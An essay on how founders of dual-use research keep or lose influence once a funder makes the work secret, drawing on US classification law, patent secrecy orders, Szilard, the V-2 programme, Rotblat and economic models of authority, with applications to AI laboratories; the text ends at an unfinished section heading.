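# Founders' influence over dual-use research after the funder imposes secrecy

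## What changes when a funder makes a research programme secret

Dual-use research produces results that serve both civilian ends and military or otherwise harmful ones. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, can be used to generate electricity or to make bombs. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or intruders exploit them. The people who begin such work often have peaceful or defensive aims. Many need a state's money or want it as a customer, and the state may then make the work secret. How much influence they keep afterwards is an old question in nuclear physics and rocketry, and it has returned now that AI laboratories supply models to classified military networks.

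Founders are the people who conceived a programme or built its core technology. The funder is the body that pays for the work and gains authority over it. In the nuclear case, the founders include Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Enrico Fermi, his Italian colleague at Columbia University. Their funder was the US government. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official history of the bomb project, records a first transfer of $6,000 from the Army and Navy for materials, reported in February 1940. In AI, the founders are a laboratory's founders and its senior designers. The term "funder" is slightly less exact in AI, because the government is often a customer paying for access to a model that private investors have already financed.

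Control over a programme includes deciding what it is for, when and against whom its product is used, and whether a test, a system or a deployment is safe enough to go ahead. Founders can lose control of one of these decisions and keep control of another. In the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, physicists assessed whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, while the government decided whether and how to use the bomb on Japan. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) treats the two as separate histories. An AI laboratory could likewise have no say over a military operation and still decide whether a new version of its model is reliable enough to release.

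An elected government has a strong claim to decide whether and how a device is used, because it answers to voters and a physicist or chief executive does not. It has a much weaker claim to know better than the designers whether the device will work safely.

### How classification works in the United States

When a state classifies information, it legally restricts access to people it has approved. In the United States, most classification rests on a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009). Its rules still governed the system in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government.

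Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials with written delegated authority may first classify information. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. They classify information as "Confidential" if the expected damage is not serious, "Secret" if it is serious, and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

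The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced on its behalf. Under this order, a physicist's notebook or a company's training method does not become classified merely because it is dangerous. A research contract is the most obvious way to create the required tie to the government. Once that tie exists, the founders no longer decide for themselves whether their work is classified. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

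The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and from classifying basic research that is "not clearly related to the national security". It is hard to say how much protection that last clause gives, since the officials who want to classify a result also judge first whether the relation is clear.

A person can read classified information only after an agency head, or someone acting for one, finds them eligible and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. This official permission is called a clearance, and the state can withdraw it. Even cleared people receive only the information their own task requires, a restriction known as the need-to-know rule or compartmentalisation. For the most sensitive work, a few senior officials can create special access programmes, which add stricter conditions and keep the number of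 people with access small.

The order allows agencies to waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers, former presidents and vice presidents, and people who once held senior policy posts by presidential appointment. It contains no such waiver for the scientists who invented the classified technology.

People who hold classified information can challenge its status, and anyone else can ask for a declassification review. Appeals in both cases go to an interagency panel. ISOO reported that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. A founder who thinks secrecy is hiding a safety problem can therefore seek a review, but the process is slow.

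### "Born secret" information

Since 1946, the United States has restricted nuclear information under a statute and nearly all other classified information under presidential orders, according to a history by the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of security classification, Arvin Quist describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to have set up a programme for restricting information. The 1946 Act also moved atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

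The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, stresses how new it was for a category to cover relevant knowledge no matter who produced it, or where, or how. Information that met the description was secret from the moment it existed, without an official having to classify it, and was later called "born secret". The 1954 Act kept the category in similar terms and excluded data that the government had declassified. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, notes that the Manhattan Project had already treated all its atomic-energy information as born classified before the Act.

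The doctrine soon caused trouble. Physicists with no connection to the bomb project wrote popular articles on how to build one, using published science. Censoring the articles would confirm that they contained real secrets, while approving them would seem to vouch for their contents. Shapin relates that the Commission settled on "no comment".

No equivalent law covers AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect that if Congress passed one on the atomic model, courts would treat a ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. American courts presume prior restraints to be unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Nobody has yet brought such a case. The government does have at least one nuclear precedent, which Quist cites in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, in which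 a federal district court blocked an article describing how to manufacture a hydrogen bomb.

### Secrecy orders on patents

A government can also impose secrecy on private inventions through the patent office. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of an interested agency considers that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), a notice by the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes the process. While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. The order lasts one year, but the agency can have it renewed annually. An inventor can petition for release or for permission to disclose, but the office forwards the petition to the relevant defence agency, which decides.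 The office expects about five petitions for release a year.

The mildest type of secrecy order mainly prevents unlawful export and still allows ordinary business use. A stricter type requires the inventor to handle the patent application like any other classified document, and a general order covers cases that fit neither type.

*Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table published by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the latest official count from the patent office. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored most of the new ones.

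These numbers can mislead readers about how often the state silences a lone inventor. FAS (2016) found that most orders fall on inventions developed with government involvement. FAS notes that the law also permits orders on inventions that a private person made and owns without public support, but there were 25 of these "John Doe" orders in 2023 and none in 2024. FAS considers these orders the legally doubtful ones because they restrain the speech of a private citizen or business in advance.

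### Commercial secrecy, and how AI differs from the bomb

Companies keep secrets as well, and AI laboratories keep many. According to Quist, trade secrets and scientists' habit of withholding results until they could publish first were almost the only limits on the flow of American science before 1940, apart from a small amount of military work. The important difference is that a laboratory's leaders can publish a method, show it to an outside tester or brief a regulator whenever they judge that safety requires it, whereas with classified work they need an official's permission, even for their own results. A trade secret also loses its status once it becomes widely known, whereas under Obama's order an unauthorised disclosure does not declassify information.

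Founders can use commercial secrecy to hide a dangerous flaw from the public and the government, but they still decide whether to do so and are to blame if they do.

The atomic bomb is an imperfect guide to AI, first because the funding differs. Only a state could have paid for the Manhattan Project, whereas private capital pays for most AI development. Ord puts American spending on the bomb at $15 million in the three years before the government fully committed and $1.8 billion in the three years after. In 2022 he expected companies to take the place of competing national programmes, and so far he has been right. He also observed that the new technologies were not weapons and that the world was not on the brink of total war. Those differences are less reassuring once a military has a model on its classified networks.

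Because private investors fund AI development, the government often has to buy access or ask for it, whereas in 1943 it funded Los Alamos and could see the work on the bomb without asking. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages AI developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

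The ease of copying AI models weakens an AI founder's influence. Every atomic bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium from enormous plants, and American officials argued after the war over whether the real secret lay in written facts or in the skill of people and factories. A finished AI model is a file of numbers that anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can copy and run without its makers. The file in effect contains much of the designers' skill, so a customer with a copy can keep using the model after the designers object or leave. The customer still needs somebody to build the next model, which is probably where an AI founder has the most influence.

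### Szilard's campaign for secrecy, 1939–40

Scientists sometimes begin the secrecy themselves, without a state forcing it on them, as the founders did in the nuclear case. Since 1933 Szilard had kept quiet his idea of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear event releases neutrons that set off further events. He even assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When news of fission broke in January 1939, he saw that uranium might sustain such a reaction.

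On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in France. He proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. His colleague Fermi doubted that fission would yield a weapon and thought caution meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. In March, experiments at Columbia and in France showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi and Szilard sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them back.

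The self-censorship scheme needed every capable group to agree, but Joliot-Curie would not delay his results. His team published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April, the second time reporting a neutron count high enough for a chain reaction. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, his refusal largely ended the scheme. Ord recounts that German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and that a secret project in the war office followed immediately.

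The second attempt went better. In February 1940, having heard nothing further from Washington, Szilard used the threat of publishing to get the government's attention. He sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to set up a chain reaction in uranium and graphite, and took a copy to Albert Einstein, who wrote that the paper would appear in due course if the government was not interested. The government's uranium committee met again and asked Szilard to defer publication, which he did. At about this time, the promised $6,000 reached Columbia.

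The next secret was a measurement made at Columbia, which showed that graphite would work very well as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard wanted the result kept unpublished. Fermi resisted until George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong result, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist, quoted by Mark and Scher, suggests that the American result might have changed the German programme significantly. Perhaps it would have, but according to Ord's evidence, the programme also had only moderate political backing and seems never to have considered a workable design for a uranium bomb.

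By then other physicists were coming to Szilard for advice. Late in May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper called "Atomic energy from U238" and asked whether to withhold it. The paper concerned the common form of uranium, which a reactor can turn into plutonium, the second route to a bomb. It stayed unpublished during the war. Quist writes that voluntary withholding was well established by the middle of 1940. Fermi later said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started the secrecy, and that Szilard was mostly responsible. Wellerstein, in *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, also credits physicists with introducing it.

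Szilard had been able to end his own secrecy, and he had used that power to his advantage by threatening to publish. He could not end the Army's secrecy. After the military took charge in 1942, it applied compartmentalisation to the scientists themselves, as Shapin describes, so many of the project's leading researchers could learn only what their own work required. When Szilard petitioned the President over the bomb's use in 1945, he no longer had a paper he could threaten to publish.

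## How funding, ownership and classification transfer authority

By 1945 the Army had the right to decide almost everything about the bomb, but it still relied on physicists to explain what the bomb could do. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a matter will usually approve what a well-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

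The economists Aghion and Tirole wrote mainly about firms, and their paper does not discuss classification. We can apply their model to a secret programme by treating the state as the boss and the founders as subordinates, and asking how secrecy changes what each side knows.

### A model of who gets their way

The funder can carry out one of several possible projects, or none. At the start neither side knows what any project would bring, and some are bad enough that doing nothing beats picking blindly. The funder investigates, and with probability E it learns everything relevant. Otherwise it learns nothing. The founders do the same with probability e. This leads to one of the following results:

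- The funder learns the facts and picks the project it likes best. This has probability E.
- The funder learns nothing, the founders learn the facts, and the funder approves what they propose. This has probability (1−E)e.
- Neither side learns anything, and no project goes ahead. This has probability (1−E)(1−e).

In the second case, the funder has no information of its own. It could refuse the founders' proposal, but it expects to gain something by accepting. If the funder's favourite project is worth B to it, the founders' favourite is worth αB to it on average, where α is above zero and at most one. The funder therefore does better to accept the proposal than to overrule the founders and risk something worse.

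The figures in the table are illustrative and don't come from a real programme. Suppose a ministry with little expertise pays for work that the founders understand well, so that E=0.2 and e=0.8. The founders' choice prevails with probability (1−E)e = 0.8×0.8 = 0.64. The state then classifies the work, hires its own experts and cuts the founders off from new results, so that E=0.7 and e=0.3. The probability falls to 0.3×0.3 = 0.09. If only E or only e had changed, it would have fallen to 0.24.

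Secrecy can also increase the founders' influence. If they keep their access while secrecy bars the funder from consulting outsiders, E might fall to 0.1 while e stays at 0.8. The founders' choice would then prevail with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

| Illustrative case | E | e | Funder's own choice | Founders' proposal | No project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before secrecy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
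| Funder has its own experts, founders cut off | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Funder cut off from outside advice | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The funder holds all the formal authority in every case. Founders gain real authority when they are the only experts the funder can consult, and they lose it when the funder has another source of expertise or when they lose access.

The 0.09 covers only the proposals that an uninformed funder approves. Founders also get what they want when an informed funder wants the same thing. In a simple version of the model with two worthwhile projects, both sides favour the same one with probability β, and the founders' preferred project goes ahead with probability Eβ+(1−E)e. The damaging kind of secrecy lowers this probability from 0.82 to 0.72 if β is 0.9, and from 0.74 to 0.44 if β is 0.5. Founders who agree with the government may therefore hardly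 notice that they have lost authority until they disagree about something.

### Effort, candour and deadlines

So far E and e have been fixed numbers, but in the full model each side chooses how hard to investigate. The founders raise e until (1−E)b=g′(e), where b is what they gain from their favourite project and g′(e) is the extra disutility of raising e slightly. The more the funder knows, the more often it will overrule them, and the less reason they have to develop proposals. If b is 1 and the disutility of effort is e²/2, the founders choose e=1−E. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.7 then lowers e from 0.8 to 0.3, the same fall as in the table, even though no one has lost access.

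The funder investigates harder when it has more at stake, when it expects the founders to know less, and when their aims differ more from its own. The stakes rise when a research topic turns into a weapon, so we should expect the state to want its own experts around then.

Aghion and Tirole also consider whether the founders would share knowledge that makes the funder's investigation easier. When the funder has formal authority, sharing benefits the founders only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, they would share when β is 0.9 but not when it is 0.5. This is bad for safety because the experts who know most also have the most influence to lose by telling the funder. Scientists have other motives too, including not wanting an accident, so the result describes one incentive rather than predicting what they will do.

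A funder that supervises many programmes has less time for each, which leaves more real authority with the people below. A short deadline also makes the funder investigate less thoroughly. In wartime, haste should therefore have increased the physicists' influence over technical questions, even as compartmentalisation reduced it. Some superiors build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, but the state probably considers a military use important if a founder is objecting to it.

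A funder can also give founders formal authority. It has most reason to do so when a decision matters little to it and a lot to them, or when it trusts them to choose as it would. By this reasoning, a government might let physicists decide whether a test is safe, since neither side wants a disaster, but it would not let them decide whether to bomb a city. It could also let them proceed without approval and keep the power to stop them later, though that power would be difficult to use.

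### What the model leaves out

In this model, a party knows either everything relevant or nothing, so an informed funder is never mistaken. A real funder may overrule founders who are right because the experts it hired are wrong. For technical safety, this is perhaps the model's most serious omission.

The model also covers one decision at a time, so a single pair of figures for a whole programme would hide differences between decisions. The physicists might have a high e on whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and a low e on how Japan's government would respond to a bombing. The model also makes e depend on the founders' effort, but a state can push e close to zero by withdrawing a clearance, however hard they work.

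An uninformed funder can be less obliging than the model suggests, because an official who doubts a proposal's value can decline to act on it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official members of the government's uranium committee in 1939 were Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards, and two ordnance officers. Szilard and several other physicists attended the first meeting, on 21 October. The physicists presumably knew far more about fission than the officers, yet the committee provided little money for months.

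In the basic version, every project that goes ahead is at least tolerable to both sides, so the founders never need to quit. Aghion and Tirole say that a right to leave would matter if the funder's choice could seriously harm the subordinate, which seems closer to the position of a scientist who thinks a weapon's use is wrong. The probabilities show who gets their way, not who should. When an elected government overrules founders on the use of a weapon, the founders' probability falls, but the decision may well be better.

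### Residual control

Formal authority often comes from a contract or from ownership. No contract can list every use of a new technology, so someone has to decide the cases it leaves out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the power to decide these cases residual rights of control, and they define ownership as holding those rights. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. If the publisher later wants another print run that the contract does not cover, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

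Paying for work differs from owning it. An insurance agent who owns the list of clients is more independent than one whose company owns it, even if both earn commission. Similarly, a laboratory that takes government money keeps the residual rights over its notebooks, equipment or models unless a contract or a law transfers them. Classification is one such legal transfer, because it overrides whatever the contract says about publication. Grossman and Hart allow for this when they say that owners keep the rights they have not given away and that the government has not "taken by force".

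Grossman and Hart divide a business relationship into two periods. In the first, each side makes investments that a contract cannot fully specify. In the second, a decision arises that nobody foresaw, and the parties can negotiate over it. They always reach an efficient deal, but the owner gets better terms because it can refuse. A party that expects to be in the weaker position later will invest less at the start. The owner cannot solve this by promising to use its residual rights only when that would be helpful, because nobody can write down in advance what those rights will cover. A founder who sells to a state on the informal understanding that it will rarely interfere has the same problem.

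The efficient deal depends on both sides knowing the same facts, and secrecy prevents that. A designer who never learns that a customer has found a new use for a technology cannot refuse it or ask for better terms, even if the contract leaves the designer the right to do so. Grossman and Hart mention in a footnote that the right to audit can be a residual right. Under secrecy, founders may need to write that right into the contract more than any other, and the same is true of the usage terms in AI contracts.

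### Szilard's chain-reaction patent

Szilard voluntarily gave away the rights to his chain-reaction patent. He filed the British application in June 1934 and had some difficulty finding anyone in government who wanted to keep it secret. On 27 September 1935 he explained his ideas at the War Office's research department in Woolwich. Coombes (1935), the War Office's Director of Artillery, replied on 8 October that the department saw no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted the patent as a gift in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive website.

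The archive's description of Szilard as the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb seems to overstate what his patent contained. He filed it more than four years before anyone discovered fission, and it does not describe a bomb. Szilard knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction, and his examples relied on heavier kinds of neutron for which there was no good evidence. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. He heard about fission a few weeks later and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

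The Admiralty now controlled Szilard's patent, but other physicists could still think of the idea themselves. Ord reports that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934. After the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently worked out the possibility within about a week. The patent therefore transferred little influence from Szilard to the Admiralty. His influence in 1939 came mostly from having thought about chain reactions for longer than anyone else, which in the model's terms is real authority.

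Szilard's effort to get his patent back shows how the right to release information can spread to people who were not party to the original arrangement. On 7 June 1949 Perrin (1949), an official in the atomic energy division of Britain's Ministry of Supply, told Szilard that he saw no reason to keep the application secret. He wanted to check first with the US Atomic Energy Commission, as Szilard had suggested, and the Admiralty then had to lift the secrecy order. In July Perrin added that the ministry thought the patent legally invalid and had no interest in it, but he could not easily discuss the reasons in detail with Szilard because the specification was still secret. The Commission raised no objection, and by 5 August Perrin expected the Admiralty to assign the application back to Szilard.

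American secrecy lasted longer. In August 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told Szilard that the patent office considered his application "Chain Reactions" allowable but would normally issue the patent only after declassification. Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents* records that the reactor patent Szilard shared with Fermi, filed in December 1944, was issued in May 1955.

### Secrecy orders and later invention

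Unlike Szilard, who wanted secrecy, most inventors who received wartime secrecy orders had not asked for them. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied what happened to them afterwards. Under a law of July 1940, the US patent office issued an order as soon as any one of four reviewing agencies recommended it. Lifting an order early required all four to agree, which could take two to six months. Inventors could not appeal and faced up to two years in prison for disclosure. They could offer the invention to the government and ask for compensation if they eventually received a patent.

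The patent office issued roughly 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, about one for every 25 patents filed. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, and fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear patents. An invention from 1940 could therefore have been secret for five years, and a similar one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference to study the effects of long secrecy.

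He found 8,475 secret applications in the archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. For comparison, he used 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, partly because the mass release did not apply to them. To measure the effect on firms, he examined how the change in their patenting between the 1930s and 1946–1960 varied with the share of their wartime applications that the office had made secret.

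Firms with a high share of secret patents were more likely to stop patenting in the affected areas of technology, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect came mainly from small firms and firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Fewer later patents built on patents that had long been secret. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites an earlier version of the study, in which secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940.

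Gross also searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 they were about as common as stems from other patents, so secrecy seems to have delayed sales but not prevented them. Secrecy also achieved its purpose, since new terms from secret patents rarely appeared in print before the war ended.

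Because the firm results rely on patents, Gross cannot be certain whether the affected firms invented less or just patented less. He leans towards less invention because small firms reacted most, whereas large firms would have reacted more if firms had only changed how they protected their inventions. His study measures later invention, not founders' influence, and has no data on whether inventors had any say in how the armed forces used their secret devices. Its results fit the idea that people put less effort into work when they expect to gain less from it, and that a government contract can make up for some of the loss.

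### Britain's exclusion from the American programme

Britain had more to bargain with than a patent. Its MAUD committee, which grew out of a memorandum by the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. The British had worked out that the bomb needed fast neutrons, a point the American programme had overlooked for two years. The British programme was effectively the founder, and the United States became the funder.

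Ord recounts that Britain sent the MAUD report to Washington, where Briggs, who had formal authority, filed it away without showing it to the American physicists who could have used it. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. The programme that followed employed about one in a thousand Americans at its peak.

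Britain missed its best moment to negotiate. Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in October 1941, when Britain was ahead, but the British government responded coolly. By the summer of 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, was warning Churchill that Britain's lead was shrinking and that it should join forces while it still had something to offer. Early in 1943 the Americans restricted the exchange to information the recipient could use in the current war. In the model's terms, E had risen quickly, and Britain's e was falling because it no longer saw much of the work.

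Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in August 1943 with the secret Quebec Agreement. Each country promised not to use the bomb against a third country or share information with others without the other's consent. No individual founder of the bomb ever obtained such a veto. The agreement gave Britain much weaker rights after the war. Churchill gave up any claim to industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the American President considered fair, which left the United States with residual control over them.

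In July 1945, the British consented to the bomb's use against Japan. They had the formal right to refuse, but the United States owned the plants and the bombs and had most of the information about both, and it's hard to imagine a refusal would have stopped the attack.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed, again secretly, to continue full cooperation after Japan's defeat. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that cooperation. It barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed, and its rules on restricted data closed off information about weapons too. Because the wartime agreements were secret, most members of Congress passed the Act without knowing about them or the contractual rights they gave Britain, which the Act overrode.

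Britain gave up its veto over use of the atomic bomb in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of information. It still had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and it tested its own bomb in October 1952. The United States agreed to share weapons information again in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Regaining expertise seems to have helped Britain more than its written rights did, but this required a national weapons programme, which a scientist who loses a clearance cannot start.

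## How a programme's purpose moves toward weapons

Authority over a secret programme can change hands while everyone still agrees on what the programme is for. Often the purpose changes as well, gradually enough that nobody has to announce it. A simple account of the process has four steps:

1. The founders need more money than civilian supporters can provide, and only the military offers it.
2. The military sets its own milestones, which displace those of the founders.
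3. The original reason for the work lapses, but the work goes on.
4. Secrecy keeps the founders from checking whether the threat that justifies the work is real.

German rocketry in the 1930s is a well-known example of military funding displacing a peaceful goal. Work on the atomic bomb continued after its founders' reason for building it no longer applied. During the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s, analysts with high clearances spent years preparing for a Soviet missile force that did not exist.

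### From the rocket society to the V-2

The Verein für Raumschiffahrt (Society for Space Travel) was a German club whose founders wanted to build the rockets that the theorist Hermann Oberth had described. Darling, in *Verein für Raumschiffahrt*, puts its membership at about 500. It had a journal, *Die Rakete*, and a test site, the Raketenflugplatz ("rocket airfield"), on an abandoned ammunition dump in Berlin. By 1932 the society was struggling.

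The army had been studying rockets as weapons since 1929. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, traces the interest to Karl Becker, who headed the ballistics and munitions section of Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office. Becker had worked on the Paris Gun, which in 1918 fired about 320 shells into Paris from eighty miles away. He wanted solid-fuel rockets to carry chemical weapons over a battlefield, and liquid-fuel missiles with a longer range and a heavier payload than any gun. Dornberger (1963), an officer under Becker who later ran the programme, recalled that their first enquiries uncovered "more fiction than fact".

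The society's rockets attracted the army's interest in the spring of 1932, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German research in the field of rocketry and space flight (1920-1945)*. That autumn Ordnance offered a place to Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student in the Berlin group. Several prominent members of the society objected, but he accepted. The historian Neufeld says in a National WWII Museum interview, *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), that army officers arranged for von Braun to write a secret physics dissertation on liquid-fuel rockets at the University of Berlin. He also got to use an army test range at Kummersdorf, outside the city.

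After Hitler came to power in 1933, the military took over all rocket work and shut down the enthusiasts' projects. Neufeld describes a programme that grew under absolute secrecy from a handful of people to hundreds and then thousands. The closures presumably weakened von Braun's bargaining position, because he no longer had a civilian group in Germany to return to if he disliked the army's aims.

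In 1936 the army's commander-in-chief approved the concept for a large missile, the A-4, later known as the V-2. Dornberger set its requirements as an artilleryman: it had to carry a one-tonne warhead 270 kilometres, twice the range of the Paris Gun with a hundred times its payload. This called for an engine far beyond an amateur club's means, and a space rocket would need a powerful engine too. According to a review of Neufeld's biography in The New York Review of Books, interplanetary travel remained von Braun's primary purpose all his life. He and the army could therefore agree for years about what to build next despite having different ultimate purposes for it.

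When war began in September 1939, Dornberger persuaded the army's new commander-in-chief, Walther von Brauchitsch, to declare the project urgent. In return, von Brauchitsch wanted the missile ready by September 1941 instead of 1943. The army was already starting to build a factory for the missile, which had not yet flown. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942 but was not ready for mass production until 1944. Neufeld attributes the delay mainly to the difficulty of the technology. The programme's leaders had also argued that Germany must not fall behind other powers in a missile race, though they had only sketchy information about foreign work. They knew too little about Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, for him to have any technical influence on them.

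In March 1944, a little over eleven years after von Braun joined the army's programme, the Gestapo arrested him, his brother and two colleagues. According to Neufeld's interview with the National WWII Museum, they were apparently arrested for saying, while drunk at a party, that Germany would probably lose the war and that their main task was to build a spaceship, which had been von Braun's original purpose. Dornberger and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, got them released.

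V-2 strikes killed about 5,000 people. At least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died as a result of the programme, whose leaders had decided with Speer's ministry to use prisoners in production. Neufeld considers the missile an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb.

This history is weaker evidence of a changing purpose than it first appears, because the purpose of von Braun's own work changed but that of the army's programme did not. The army began its own project three years before it hired von Braun, as Air & Space Magazine's *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry* also notes, and it wanted weapons from the start. In von Braun, it hired one of the civilian programme's brightest engineers, and it later shut down the rest of that programme.

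It is also hard to say how much von Braun resisted. He joined the Nazi party in 1937 and became a junior SS officer in 1940, apparently under pressure both times, but Neufeld says von Braun grew quite loyal to a government that was spending so much on rockets.

### The bomb after the German threat had gone

The founders of the atomic bomb proposed a weapon themselves, but many of them wanted it for a narrower purpose than the one it eventually served. One of these, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, saw early in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and took months to decide whether to work on it. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a passage from his later memoir that gives his justification. If the Allies had the bomb too, they could threaten to retaliate, and Germany would not dare to use its own. He never envisaged using the weapon, even against Germany.

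Rotblat described his hesitation to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. In August 1939 he showed his rough calculations to his professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein said that he would not do such work himself but that Rotblat must follow his own conscience. Germany overran Poland a few weeks later, and this convinced Rotblat to go ahead. He took his plan to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, who ran the Liverpool laboratory where he worked. Chadwick later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, and Rotblat joined them at Los Alamos in January 1944.

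Rotblat (1985) recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, came to dinner in March 1944 at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally. In the interview with Sherwin four years after the article, Rotblat remembered Groves calling this only one of the project's purposes. That is a much less startling remark for a general, and Rotblat had admitted in 1985 that he did not have the exact words.

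Talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who expected an arms race between East and West, added to Rotblat's doubts. Rotblat also saw how much labour and money the Americans needed to make a bomb, and thought Germany was unlikely to manage the same while fighting a losing war. In October 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat decided to leave.

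Chadwick passed the request to the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy and of planning to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, for reasons that he says had nothing to do with the project. Chadwick had approved the meetings, but they broke a security rule. The agents had given dates for the supposed conversations, and Rotblat could show that the dates were false.

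The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. On the train between Washington and New York, he lost a box that held all his research notes and correspondence, and he never recovered it. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear-war analyst and later a whistleblower, wrote that officials threatened to deport Rotblat to keep him quiet. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) repeats this. Rotblat mentions no such threat in his published account of his departure or in his interview with Sherwin.

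In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Rotblat's biographer Brown (2025) considers his departure from Los Alamos "far more complicated" than the 1985 account made it, though no less noble. Brown notes that Chadwick saw clear advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, because nobody in England had more experience with the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Rotblat therefore had a superior who could use him elsewhere and a country to return to. An American physicist at Los Alamos would probably have found it harder to leave.

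### Why almost nobody else left

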